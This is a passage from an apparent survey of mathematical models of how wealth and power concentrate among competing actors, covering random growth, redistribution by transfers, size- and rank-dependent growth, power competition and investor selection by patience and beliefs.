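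The actor with the highest long-run average growth rate still dominates eventually, because deviations from that average fade. But a temporary spell of fast growth is easy to mistake for a high long-run average. The correlation between an actor's total growth over a period and its growth rate at the end of that period falls slowly, reaching 10 per cent only after about 50τ. With τ at three years, it is still 24 per cent after 30 years. So among the actors that have grown most over three decades, unusually many will be in a spell of fast growth that is about to fade.

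### Growth-rate shocks that last

If nothing pulls growth rates back, no long-run average exists. In the simplest version, each actor's growth rate follows a random walk, changing every year by a random step with standard deviation η and keeping the change. A step taken in year *u* affects growth in all the remaining *t* − *u* years, so it moves log size at year *t* by (*t* − *u*) times the step. Squaring these effects and adding them up over all years gives log size a variance of about

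η²*t*³/3.

Proportional shocks contribute only σ²*t* to the variance. With a volatility of 10 per cent and permanent yearly steps of 0.2 percentage points in the growth rate, the steps contribute more than the shocks after about 87 years.

The variance now grows so fast that today's fastest actor becomes less likely to lead as time passes. Suppose two actors start equal and one of them grows a percentage point faster. Its expected lead grows in proportion to *t*, but the noise grows in proportion to *t*√*t* rather than √*t*, so its chance of leading falls towards 50 per cent instead of rising towards 100.

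| Chance that the actor that is faster today | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leads, with proportional shocks of 3 per cent | 77% | 95% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| leads, with permanent changes of 0.2 points a year | 97% | 81% | 73% | 58% |
| is still the faster one, with the same permanent changes | 87% | 69% | 64% | 54% |

*Two actors start equal, with an initial growth gap of one percentage point and independent shocks. Each row has only one kind of shock.*

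Permanent changes in growth rates still concentrate wealth. If two actors start with equal sizes and equal growth rates, and each rate then changes randomly by 0.2 percentage points a year, there is a 63 per cent chance that one of them holds more than 90 per cent of their total after 200 years. If their growth rates stay equal and only their sizes receive proportional shocks of 10 per cent a year, reaching about the same chance takes 1,000 years. But no one can predict which actor will dominate, and the lead keeps switching between them, though at longer and longer intervals.

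A pure random walk is too extreme for very long forecasts because it lets growth rates drift to any level. A slow pull towards an average is more plausible, and the results then depend on how far ahead we forecast. If deviations from the average last about a century, growth over the next decade is much as it would be if changes in the growth rate were permanent. Over ten thousand years, many deviations arise and fade, and they act like proportional shocks.

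### Temporary fast growers

Growth rates may also switch between a few levels, as when a start-up becomes a mature company. *Determination of Pareto Exponents in Economic Models Driven by Markov Multiplicative Processes* (Beare and Toda, 2022) analyses actors that switch at random between types with different growth rates. Occasionally an actor dies and a new one of standard size replaces it. The distribution of sizes then stabilises, and its upper tail follows a power law, so the number of actors larger than *S* is proportional to *S*^(−α) when *S* is large.

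With one type, the exponent α solves a simple equation. Let *G* be an actor's random growth factor in a year. An actor is above size *S* at the end of the year if it survives and was above *S*/*G* at the start, and the number of actors above *S*/*G* is *G*^α times the number above *S*. For the number above *S* to stay constant,

survival rate × average of *G*^α = 1.

With several types, a matrix replaces the left-hand side, with one entry for each possible switch, and its largest eigenvalue must equal 1.

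For example, suppose 3 per cent of actors die each year. An actor grows by 15 per cent in a fast year and not at all in a slow one. After a fast year, the chance of another is 75 per cent, and after a slow year, the chance of a fast one is 3 per cent. Fast spells then last four years on average, and the equation gives an α of about 1.2. Because α is above 1, the largest actor's share of the total tends to zero as the number of actors grows. If fast spells last eight years on average, α falls to about 0.7, and a few actors hold a substantial part of the total no matter how many actors there are in all. Whether wealth concentrates therefore depends on how long fast growth lasts as well as how fast it is.

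In the first case, about 11 per cent of all actors are growing fast at any time, compared with about 20 per cent of the very largest. Most of the very largest actors reached their size through fast growth but are no longer growing.

Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Inequality*, found signs of temporary fast growth in the rise of top incomes in the United States. In the data they reviewed, the top 1 per cent's share of income rose by at least five percentage points after the 1970s. They first asked whether random growth alone could have produced such a fast rise. In their model, incomes receive proportional shocks, and workers retire after 30 years on average and new ones replace them. They raised the volatility of incomes from 10 to about 16 per cent and calculated how long inequality would take to reach its new long-run level.

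The predicted time was far too long. The distribution as a whole takes about 20 years to move halfway to its new shape, average income takes about 40 years, and measures that give the most weight to the very top take up to 100 years. A version without shocks shows why the top changes so slowly. If incomes grow by a steady 2.2 per cent a year relative to the economy, someone who starts work after the change needs over a century to reach ten times the starting income. Until then, everyone at that level was already working when the change happened. Adding sudden large jumps in income makes convergence at the top even slower.

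Gabaix and colleagues then added a group whose incomes grow fast for about six years on average before slowing permanently. When they raised this group's growth advantage over other workers from 5 to 13 percentage points a year, the model reproduced the rapid rise. After six years, a 13-point advantage multiplies a worker's relative income by about 2.2. The top fills with workers whose fast growth happens to last longer. About one fast grower in 28 would keep the advantage for 20 years if none retired, which would multiply their relative income by more than 13.

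The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Gabaix and colleagues had no precise estimate of how long fast growth lasts, and they call their figures suggestive. Plain random growth still falls short when only wage data are used, but by less. They also show that inequality could rise immediately if a change in pay raised the highest incomes by the largest percentages. If their main explanation is right, rapid concentration reflects real but temporary differences in growth rates. A typical fast grower would then come nowhere near the ratio of about 180 to 1 that a 13-point gap would produce if it lasted 40 years.

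### New and faster arrivals

Even if every actor's growth rate stays constant, a faster-growing actor may arrive later and take a long time to overtake the incumbent. Suppose an incumbent grows at 10 per cent a year, and 20 years later a newcomer appears at the incumbent's original size and grows at 11 per cent. Without noise, the newcomer needs 200 years to catch up.

*Competing growth processes with random growth rates and random birth times* (2019) studies contests in which new families keep appearing at random times, each with its own random growth rate below a fixed ceiling. For a rough calculation in a simple case, suppose one family arrives each year, all start at the same size, and their growth rates are drawn uniformly between zero and the ceiling. By year *u*, the best rate so far is typically below the ceiling by about one part in *u*. Earlier families have had more time to grow,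 but later ones are more likely to include an exceptional rate. These effects balance around year √*t*, so the largest family after *t* years typically arrived around then. After 100 years, that is around year 10, and after 10,000 years, around year 100.

Every leader in this example eventually loses its place to a faster-growing newcomer, but takeovers become rarer as the highest growth rates cluster near the upper limit. If growth rates have no upper limit, ever faster newcomers make the total grow faster than exponentially.

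### How much of an observed lead to believe

In practice, an observer sees growth over a limited period and must decide how much of an actor's lead will last. Suppose actors' lasting growth rates follow a bell curve with variance *V* around a common average. Growth measured over *T* years equals the lasting rate plus luck. Under proportional shocks, the luck has variance σ²/*T*, so the variance of measured growth across actors is *V* + σ²/*T*. The part of a measured lead that an observer should expect to last is therefore the fraction

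*V*/(*V* + σ²/*T*).

If lasting rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, volatility is 5 per cent and the record covers ten years, *V* is 0.0001, σ²/*T* is 0.00025 and the fraction is 0.29. An actor that has grown 4 points a year faster than another then probably has a lasting advantage of only about 1.1 points, and there is about a one-in-six chance that its lasting rate is lower than the other's.

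| Spread of lasting rates; volatility | 3 years of data | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point; 5 per cent | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1 point; 10 per cent | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 10 points; 30 per cent | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

*Fraction of a measured lead that an observer should expect to last.*

The fraction reaches one half after σ²/*V* years. In the model of Kemp and Bettencourt described earlier, this is also when lasting differences in growth start to explain more of the variation in size than luck does.

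The correction also works for an actor chosen because it grew fastest. With the figures from the first example, the fastest of 100 actors will typically have grown about 4.7 points a year faster than average, but the best estimate of its lasting advantage is 1.3 points. If lasting rates don't follow a bell curve and a few are exceptionally high, the formula reduces the largest leads too much.

An observer can estimate the fraction without knowing *V* or σ, because it equals the correlation between the actors' growth in successive periods of *T* years. Each actor's measured growth is its lasting rate plus luck, which is independent between periods. Only the lasting rates make the two measurements vary together, so their covariance is *V*. Each measurement has variance *V* + σ²/*T*, so the correlation is *V*/(*V* + σ²/*T*), the same fraction. Economists have measured such correlations across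 decades, and a correlation of 0.3 would mean that about 30 per cent of a lead in growth in one decade carries over to the next.

Growth-rate shocks that fade can make this estimate too high. Suppose all actors have the same long-run average growth rate and deviations from it last about three years, as in the earlier example. Growth in one decade then has a correlation of about 0.2 with growth in the next, because some periods of fast growth span both decades. With a ten-year gap between the decades, the correlation falls below 0.01. Comparing periods with a gap between them is therefore a better test of whether an advantage lasts.

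### Learning that narrows the gap

Even a real growth advantage can shrink if slower actors learn. Kemp and Bettencourt (2023), in *Learning increases growth and reduces inequality in shared noisy environments*, follow Kelly in modeling growth as repeated betting. Each actor receives a private signal about an uncertain event and divides its wealth among the possible outcomes according to how reliable it believes the signal is. Its growth rate equals the highest rate the signal allows, minus a penalty for misjudging the signal's reliability.

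Actors with equally good opportunities can grow at different rates if they hold different beliefs. For example, actors might bet at fair odds on two equally likely outcomes, using a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. An actor that believes the correct figure grows by 8.2 per cent per bet. One that believes the figure is 60 per cent grows by 6.1 per cent, and one that believes it is 90 per cent shrinks by about 7 per cent because it stakes too much on each signal.

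As the actors observe more outcomes, their beliefs all approach 70 per cent. In the model, the variance of these beliefs falls in proportion to 1/*t*² over long periods. Kemp and Bettencourt report the same rate of decline for the variance of growth rates. The growth-rate variance should fall even faster once beliefs are nearly correct, because the growth penalty for a wrong belief is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error removes about three-quarters of the penalty.

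Such learning can prevent dominance. Suppose the actor that believes the figure is 60 per cent bets once a year and halves its error in the first ten years. Its shrinking penalty adds up to about 0.22 on the log scale over all future years. Luck aside, it ends up about a fifth smaller than an actor that knew the correct figure from the start. Without learning, the better-informed actor would hold 90 per cent of their combined wealth after about a century.

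This convergence requires all actors to face the same stable environment, receive equally informative signals and interpret them with the same model. Kemp and Bettencourt point out that growth gaps persist if some people receive better signals or use a model that can never fit the facts. Gaps also close more slowly if poverty makes learning harder, or if people with better models also learn faster. In an environment that keeps changing, what actors have learned can lose its value before slower learners catch up.

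## Models in which actors affect one another's growth

In most of the models discussed so far, actors do not affect one another's growth. Real actors tax, lend to, copy, buy and fight one another. These interactions can limit the fastest-growing actor's share or let a slower-growing one dominate permanently. The outcome depends largely on whether a lead makes further growth easier or harder.

### Transfers between actors with equal prospects

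The physicists Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Mézard proposed a simple model of growth with transfers in 2000. Bernard (2026), in *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics*, a doctoral thesis, writes it as

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = σξᵢ(*t*)*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − Σⱼ *J*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the wealth of actor *i*. The terms on the right are:

- σξᵢ(*t*)*x*ᵢ, the actor's own random gain or loss, which is a proportional shock with volatility σ.
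- Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, what the actor receives from all the others. *J*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of *j*'s wealth that flows to *i* each year.
- Σⱼ *J*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ, what the actor pays to all the others.

Every term is proportional to someone's wealth because an economy should behave the same whether people count in cents or dollars.

In the simplest version, every flow has the same rate, φ/*N*, where *N* is the number of actors. This works like a flat tax. Each year every actor pays a fraction φ of its wealth into a common pot and receives an equal share, so actors with above-average wealth pay more than they get back.

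Without transfers, the relative sizes of equally fast actors spread apart forever. With transfers at any positive rate, the sizes of very many actors settle into a stable distribution. The number of actors with more than *S* times the average wealth is then proportional to *S*^(−α) when *S* is large, where

α = 1 + 2φ/σ².

Because α is always above 1, the largest actor's share tends to zero as the number of actors grows. Inequality can still be severe when α is close to 1. With transfers of 1 per cent a year, α is 3 if volatility is 10 per cent but about 1.2 if it is 30 per cent.

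### A lasting advantage against transfers

Bouchaud and Mézard gave every actor the same expected growth rate. Bernard, Bouchaud and Le Doussal (2026), in *A mean-field theory for heterogeneous random growth with redistribution*, add lasting differences, such as a city's favourable location. Without noise, they find that the fastest of very many actors permanently keeps the share

1 − φ/φc,

provided that the transfer rate φ is below a critical rate, φc. If nearly all its rivals grow at about the average rate, φc is the fastest actor's growth advantage over that average.

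Suppose the average actor grows by 2 per cent a year before transfers, the fastest grows by 6 per cent, and transfers are 1 per cent. The fastest actor's final share then follows in four steps:

1. The fastest actor is one of very many, so it gets almost nothing back from the pot. It grows at 6 − 1 = 5 per cent.
2. Once shares have settled, everyone must grow at that same rate.
3. An average actor grows by only 2 − 1 = 1 per cent on its own, so its income from the pot must supply the other 4 points. The pot pays each actor 1 per cent of average wealth. That amounts to 4 per cent of an actor's own wealth only if the actor holds a quarter of the average.
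4. Average actors make up nearly the whole population, so together they hold a quarter of the total. The fastest actor holds the remaining 75 per cent.

The fastest actor would need an advantage ten times the transfer rate to hold 90 per cent of the total. Even reaching 75 per cent takes a long time. If a million actors start with equal shares, the fastest needs about 460 years to reach half of the total.

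The critical rate is lower when rivals grow at different rates. φc is the harmonic mean of the fastest actor's leads over its rivals, which gives the closest rivals the most weight. If half of the rivals are 2 points slower and half are 6 points slower, the average lead is still 4 points but φc is 3, so the fastest actor keeps 67 per cent instead of 75. If there are very many actors and their growth rates are spread evenly up to a ceiling, φc is zero because so many of them grow nearly as fast as the fastest. Even the smallest transfers then eventually stop any one actor from holding a substantial share.

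Transfers also slow total growth in this model, because they move wealth from fast growers to slower ones. In the example, the total grows by 5 per cent a year with transfers of 1 per cent, and by only about 2 per cent once transfers exceed 4 per cent. The model leaves out the possibility that transfers might raise recipients' growth rates, for example by paying for schools.

### How noise weakens concentration

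Against a large crowd, whose shocks average out, the fastest actor loses σ²/2 of its growth advantage to noise and φ to transfers. If Σ₀ is its advantage in expected growth over the average actor, it can keep a substantial share only if

φ < Σ₀ − σ²/2.

High volatility also makes room for a different sort of concentration, in which luck matters more than the highest growth rate. For growth rates that follow a bell curve, Bernard and colleagues distinguish three long-run states, which they call phases:

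- **Delocalised.** No actor holds a substantial share.
- **Localised.** One of the very fastest actors holds a substantial share.
- **Partially localised.** A few actors hold substantial shares at any moment, but they come from a large group of moderately fast actors and soon give way to others.

The delocalised phase borders the localised phase at φ = Σ₀ − σ²/2 and the partially localised phase at φ = Σ₀²/2σ². Bernard and colleagues print the condition for the partially localised phase as σ > Σ₀², but their equations require σ² > Σ₀, because the tail exponent they give for the distribution of the largest shares, 1 − Σ₀²/σ⁴, must be positive.

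| Volatility | Transfers a year needed to prevent concentration | What happens with smaller transfers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 per cent | the fastest actor keeps a fixed share |
| 10 per cent | 3.5 per cent | one of the very fastest leads |
| 20 per cent | 2.0 per cent | border between the two noisy cases |
| 30 per cent | 0.9 per cent | leaders come and go |
| 40 per cent | 0.5 per cent | leaders come and go |

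*Very many actors, the fastest of which has an advantage of 4 percentage points over the average.*

Leaders change in the third phase because many slightly slower actors together have more chances of extreme luck than one fast actor does. With a million actors and a volatility of 30 per cent, there are tens of thousands of contenders. They grow only about 1.8 percentage points faster than average, compared with 4 for the fastest actor. Each is very unlikely to be very large at any given moment, but there are so many that a few usually are.

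Bernard and colleagues confirmed the localised phase in simulations and found signs of the partially localised phase. They could not measure that phase's growth rate precisely because errors in the formulas shrink only in proportion to 1/ln *N*, which is still about 0.07 for a million actors. The boundaries in the table are therefore approximate for any realistic population.

In the example with a 4-point advantage and 1 per cent transfers, a formula in Bernard's thesis gives the leader an average share of about 68 per cent when volatility is 10 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without noise. With this volatility, the leader has less than half of the total about 5 per cent of the time. If several actors grow almost equally fast, usually only one of them is large. To replace it, another must grow from an ordinary size to a dominant one. This takes a time proportional to ln *N*, so changes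 of leader are rare in a large population.

The thesis also corrects the boundary between the two noisy kinds of concentration. The original calculation treated the total flow of transfers as smooth, but when one actor supplies much of that flow, random changes in its growth affect everyone. Turnover at the top therefore begins at lower volatility. For a 4-point advantage and very small transfers, the corrected formula implies that it begins at a volatility of about 14 per cent rather than 20 per cent. How fast the total grows in the partially localised phase remains an open question.

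### Two or five actors instead of very many

All these boundaries apply in the limit of infinitely many actors. With only a few actors, the fastest-growing one gets back much of what it contributes to the shared pool, so transfers restrain it less. There is also no critical transfer rate above which its advantage stops mattering.

| Number of actors | Fastest actor's share with transfers of 1 per cent | With transfers of 5 per cent |
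|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 5 | 81 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 100 | 75 per cent | 4 per cent |
| very many | 75 per cent | close to zero |

*No noise. All rivals grow 4 percentage points a year more slowly than the fastest actor.*

For two actors, A and B, transfers reduce the log of A/B by (φ/2)(A/B − B/A) a year, where φ is the transfer rate. This reduction is zero when the actors are equal and grows almost in proportion to A/B when A is far ahead. The shares settle when the reduction equals the growth gap Δ. For A to hold 90 per cent, A/B must be 9, so Δ must be at least 4.4 times the transfer rate. With very many actors, Δ must be ten times the transfer rate.

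The two-actor model can also be solved exactly when growth is noisy. If volatility is 10 per cent, transfers are 1 per cent and A grows 4 percentage points faster than B, then in the long run A holds more than 90 per cent of the combined total about 36 per cent of the time and trails B about 0.1 per cent of the time. Raising volatility to 30 per cent lowers the first figure to about 32 per cent and raises the second to about 21 per cent. With very many actors, the same volatility and transfers would prevent any concentration, so the many-actor result would be seriously misleading as a forecast for two rival states or firms.

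If two actors grow equally fast with 10 per cent volatility, transfers of 1 per cent a year reduce the chance that one of them holds more than 90 per cent of the total after a millennium from 62 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. With the same transfers but 50 per cent volatility, the chance is close to 40 per cent in the long run.

When there are only two actors, transfers can speed up total growth, and Bernard cites a proof that growth is highest at an intermediate transfer rate. Small transfers from the faster actor keep the slower one large enough that its lucky years noticeably raise total growth, while large transfers take too much from the faster one. In a very large population, nearly all transfers go to ordinary actors, and simulations suggest that the benefit disappears.

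### Failures and newcomers

The last chapter of Bernard's thesis replaces the continuous shocks with sudden failures, such as bankruptcy or death, that return an actor to a small fixed size. Transfers then help it recover. In this model, the fastest actor cannot steadily dominate a very large population. In the example with a million actors, the fastest needed about 460 years to reach half of the total. With a 1 per cent chance of failure each year, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long.

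A changing group of survivors can still hold much of the total, as in the partially localised phase, but far smaller transfers prevent this when actors can fail. With an advantage of 4 points and a failure rate of 1 per cent a year, the critical transfer rate is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent without failures.

When new actors keep arriving, whether one dominates depends on the whole distribution of growth rates. *Prediction and Prevention of Disproportionally Dominant Agents in Complex Networks* (Lera, Pentland and Sornette, 2020) models a network that gains one member at each step. Existing members attract new links in proportion to their fitness multiplied by their current number of links, and some members drop out. If most members have low fitness and only a few have high fitness, one member keeps a fixed fraction of all links however large the network grows. If many members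 are nearly as fit as the best, every member's share tends to zero. For the same reason, having more close rivals lowers φc in the transfer model.

Lera and colleagues conclude that taking links away from the dominant member helps only briefly, because its fitness soon makes it dominant again or a similarly fit newcomer takes its place. They recommend first creating more high-fitness members and then raising the fitness of the weak. A one-off confiscation of wealth would likewise leave growth rates unchanged, whereas a yearly transfer reduces the leader's net growth for as long as it continues.

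Lera and colleagues applied their model to eToro, a trading platform whose users can automatically copy other users' trades, using data from July 2012 to November 2013. They counted a trader's followers as links and found that the platform was far from a winner-takes-all state. The most attractive traders were also more likely than others to lose all their followers. Lera and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the traders with the most followers had done well over short periods but did not sustain it. Their measure of "fitness" therefore probably includes much temporary success, which the model treats as lasting.

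### Growth that rises with size

A lead can also feed on itself. Suppose an actor grows according to

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^(1+ε),

with ε above zero. Its yearly growth rate, *kx*^ε, rises as it gets larger. The quantity *x*^(−ε) falls by ε*k* every year, in a straight line, and reaches zero when size becomes infinite. This happens after

*T* = 1/(ε*kx*₀^ε)

years, where *x*₀ is the starting size. The first actor to reach infinite size is therefore the one with the largest *kx*₀^ε.

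Suppose one actor starts at 100 and another at 50, and the smaller one's *k* is 30 per cent higher. If ε is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate, which outweighs the difference in *k*, so the larger actor wins. If ε is 0.2, doubling the size raises the growth rate by only 15 per cent, so the smaller actor wins. The outcome changes at an ε of about 0.38.

Since *kx*₀^ε is the actor's growth rate today, the actor that is growing fastest now always wins if both have the same ε and there is no noise. It also wins quickly. If ε is 1 and the larger actor starts out growing by 3 per cent a year, the smaller one starts at 1.95 per cent. The larger actor then holds 90 per cent after about 30 years, when it is 11 times its original size. If both growth rates stayed constant, it would need about 143 years.

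No actor can grow to infinite size, so the outcome depends on how far apart the actors are when growth reaches its limits. If growth in the example stopped after the larger actor had tripled, its share would rise only from 67 to 77 per cent. Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world depends on faster-than-exponential growth continuing for long enough.

Noise matters more here than under exponential growth, because a shock to an actor's size also changes its later growth rates. Suppose two identical actors both start out growing at 3 per cent a year, with ε at 1, and one loses 5 per cent of its size on the first day. After 33 years, the other is more than six times as large. Under exponential growth, the gap would still be 5 per cent. An actor with a higher *k* also has only a limited number of years to make up for bad luck, whereas under exponential growth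 its time is unlimited.

In a balls-in-bins model with feedback, units arrive one at a time, and an actor with *j* units receives the next one with probability proportional to a feedback function *f*(*j*). *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (Iyer, 2024) reviews and extends results on exactly when early luck becomes permanent among equal actors. If *f*(*j*) is roughly *j*^*p*, whether it does depends on the power *p*.

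| Feedback power *p* | Does one actor eventually lead forever? | Final shares |
|---|---|---|
| up to ½ | no | equal |
| between ½ and 1 | yes | equal |
| 1 | yes | random, but nobody gets everything |
| above 1 | yes | one actor receives every unit after some point |

In the proof, each actor again has its own random waiting times, which now average 1/*f*(*j*) when it has *j* units. If the sum of 1/*f*(*j*) over all *j* is finite, which requires *p* to be above 1, an actor reaches infinite size at a finite random date, and the first to do so receives all later units. A lasting lead requires only that the random differences between two actors' waiting times add up to a finite total. The variances of these differences are proportional to 1/*f*(*j*)², and their sum is finite whenever *p* is above ½.

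When *p* is between ½ and 1, therefore, one actor can lead forever even as all the actors' shares approach equality, so a permanent lead is not evidence that the leader will come to dominate.

When *p* is 2, luck can decide the contest almost at once. If two actors start with one unit each, the one that receives the next unit has a 54 per cent chance of receiving every unit after that. A 10 per cent advantage in fitness helps little at this size. If both actors start with 100 units, the fitter one loses about 12 per cent of the time, and if they start with 10,000, it almost never loses. This kind of luck can therefore decide the outcome only at the beginning, while the actors are small, whereas a proportional shock can change it at any size.

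Iyer shows that a lasting leader is either certain to emerge or certain not to, even if waiting times do not follow the usual exponential distribution. The distribution affects which of these happens. If long delays are as common for large actors as for small ones, chance differences between actors never settle and no actor leads forever. Strong feedback in a firm's average growth may therefore not secure its lead if long interruptions do not become less likely as it grows.

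### Growth that falls with size or rank

If each actor grows according to d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*p* with *p* below 1, their shares settle at the same proportions from any starting point. The ratio of two actors' sizes tends to the ratio of their *k*s raised to the power 1/(1 − *p*). One actor can still dominate if returns diminish only slightly. Of two actors, the one whose *k* is 30 per cent higher ends up with 63 per cent of the total if *p* is 0.5, but 93 per cent if *p* is 0.9.

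Growth may instead depend on an actor's rank. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as AI developers have done, and regulators may restrain whichever firm is largest. Robert Fernholz, Adrian Banner and Ioannis Karatzas developed such rank-based models for stock markets. Each rank has its own growth rate and volatility, so when two firms change places, they also exchange growth rates. In the best-known version, the Atlas model, the smallest firm has the highest growth rate and all the others share the same lower rate.

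Relative sizes settle into a stable distribution if, for every *m* smaller than the total number of actors, the average growth rate of the top *m* ranks is below the average of all ranks. If this fails for some *m*, the top *m* actors break away from the rest as a group.

Even if the largest actor grows more slowly than average, a few actors can still come to dominate. Suppose an actor's growth rate depends on its rank, and the rates for five ranks, from largest to smallest, are 3, 6, 3, 4 and 4 per cent. The average is 4 per cent, which is above the leader's rate. But the top two average 4.5 per cent, so they outgrow the other three and end up with nearly everything, while continuing to exchange the lead.

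When the condition holds and growth depends only on rank, the leader keeps changing, and in the long run each actor spends the same fraction of time in first place. The actors can still be very unequal at any given moment. With two actors, if the leader grows one percentage point more slowly than the follower and each has a volatility of 10 per cent, the leader holds more than 90 per cent of their combined size about 11 per cent of the time. If the leader grows two points more slowly, that falls to about 1 per cent of the time.

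Actors may also differ in ways unrelated to rank. Suppose A has a lasting growth advantage of Δ over B, and whichever of them leads grows more slowly by an amount *D*. If *D* is smaller than Δ, A still pulls away after it takes the lead, and its dominance is permanent. If *D* is larger, the gap keeps closing, and the fraction of time for which A leads is

(*D* + Δ)/2*D*.

With an advantage of one point and a penalty of two, A leads 75 per cent of the time. Volatility affects how far ahead the leader gets but not how often each actor leads.

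A rank penalty therefore has a lasting effect only if it exceeds the fastest actor's advantage. Transfers have a lasting effect at any positive rate, because they grow stronger as the gap widens. For the same reason, copying prevents permanent dominance only if followers gain more from it as they fall further behind, or if their gain exceeds the leader's advantage.

### Competing for power

Actors can also take resources from one another by force or influence. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models families or groups that compete for a prize in every period. Power raises an actor's chance of winning. It stands for anything from weapons to lobbying, costs money to build and decays without upkeep. Actor *i* wins with probability

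*H* = e^(λ*x*ᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(λ*x*ⱼ),

where *x*ᵢ is now its power and λ measures how strongly power affects the outcome. With λ at 4, an actor with half a unit more power than its only rival wins about 88 per cent of the time.

An actor's chance of winning, *H*, rises at a rate of λ*H*(1 − *H*) per unit of added power. This rate is greatest when *H* is one half and small when the actor is almost sure to win or lose. Closely matched actors therefore drive one another to build more power, while those far behind give up and let theirs decay. The cost of building power rises more than proportionally with speed, so catching up quickly is expensive.

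Papazyan proves that only a few arrangements are stable: all actors have no power, all have the maximum, several have the maximum while the rest have none (which he calls oligarchy), or one actor has all the power. The outcome depends on the starting positions. In his three-actor example, three close rivals become equal, two close rivals exclude a weaker third, and an actor that starts far ahead becomes a dictator.

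Larger groups are harder to keep equal. Among *N* equally powerful actors, each gains λ(*N* − 1)/*N*² per unit from a small increase in power. This gain falls towards zero as *N* grows, because an actor with many equal rivals will probably lose anyway. Once it drops below the upkeep per unit, equality at full power is no longer stable. In one of Papazyan's simulations, where λ is 4 and upkeep at full power is 0.3 per unit, twelve equal actors have enough reason to maintain their power, but thirteen do not. Dictatorships and small oligarchies can remain stable in groups of any size.

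Papazyan concludes that today's concentration of power "will not self-correct". His model supports this only under particular assumptions, and he does not test the model against data. He assumes that actors care only about the present period. If they were patient enough, equality at full power would be the only stable arrangement, a result he mentions but considers uninformative. Equality can also survive in large groups if the prize grows fast enough with the number of actors.

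Power also does not grow exponentially in this model. It has a maximum, and winners consume the prize instead of investing it, so the model has no fastest-growing actor whose eventual victory one could predict. An early advantage matters because it discourages rivals. Papazyan adds that a random shock could move a society from one arrangement to another, but that the shock must be larger the further the society is from the boundary between them. He expects that unequal outcomes would become more likely if winning a conflict also brought more power.

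## Models of investors competing in a market

Investors partly choose how fast their wealth grows by deciding how much of it to spend and which assets to hold. Prices adjust until every asset has a willing owner. Models therefore derive growth rates from investors' patience, beliefs and attitudes to risk instead of assuming the rates. The simplest models imply that one type of investor ends up owning everything.

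### Patience

Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving with the conjecture that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (quoted in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger, 2013). *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proves a version of this for households that earn wages and can save but not borrow. In the only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

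A household in this model adds to its savings when the return on capital exceeds its discount rate, the yearly return it requires to postpone spending. If capital always returned 4 per cent, two households with discount rates of 2 and 3 per cent would grow richer without limit, while a third with a rate of 5 per cent would run down its savings. The economist Hayashi attributes this split into two classes to a fixed interest rate. But as capital accumulates, each additional machine adds less to output, so the return falls. Once it drops below 3 per cent, the household with the 3 per cent rate also starts to run down its savings. The return settles at 2 per cent, where only the household with the lowest discount rate is willing to hold capital.

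Whoever owns all the capital still receives only part of the income. Trammell and Patel put capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40 per cent, and the rest goes mostly to workers. But if households can borrow against their future wages, the impatient ones eventually lose those wages too. Mitra and Sorger cite a 1982 proof by Truman Bewley that, in such an economy, every household except the most patient consumes nothing after some finite date.

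Becker's proof does not show that an economy will reach the steady state. Mitra and Sorger prove that it will if time is continuous and households foresee all future prices. From some finite date on, the most patient household owns all the capital. This need not happen if households can adjust their plans only once per period. In one counterexample, the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

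Nobody in these models faces any risk. If households might lose their wages, even impatient ones keep some savings as insurance, so the most patient household no longer owns everything. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, find that less patient households may also hold capital in the long run if the population is growing and new households start with nothing. In a model by Garleanu and Panageas, people die and newcomers all start with the same endowment, so no type dominates even though some types' wealth grows faster.

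### Accurate beliefs

When returns are uncertain, investors can also differ in how well they forecast them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the long-standing argument that markets drive out poor decision-makers. In the 1950s, Milton Friedman argued that firms which fail to maximise profits lose the resources they need to continue. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that better forecasters of stock prices would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to true values.

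The difference between expected and typical growth complicates the argument about firms. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm maximises the expected value of its future dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount of its earnings, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving forever.

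Blume and Easley (1992) showed that if all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly's gambler did, eventually holds all the wealth. But Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, notes that if nobody follows this rule, the most accurate forecasters need not win. An accurate but very cautious investor may hold so few risky assets that the wealth of a bolder investor with worse forecasts grows faster.

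The answer changes if investors also choose how much to save. Sandroni, and later Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in complete markets only patience and beliefs then determine who survives, provided that the economy's total consumption stays within fixed bounds. Attitudes to risk drop out because a cautious investor's lower spending makes up for its lower returns. When events in different years are independent, the comparison uses a survival index:

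survival index = log β − *D*, where *D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

Here β is the discount factor, the weight an investor gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. *D* measures the error in the investor's beliefs by comparing the true probability *p* of each event with the believed probability *q*. *D* is zero if the beliefs are correct. An investor vanishes, meaning that its consumption tends to zero, if its index is lower than another investor's.

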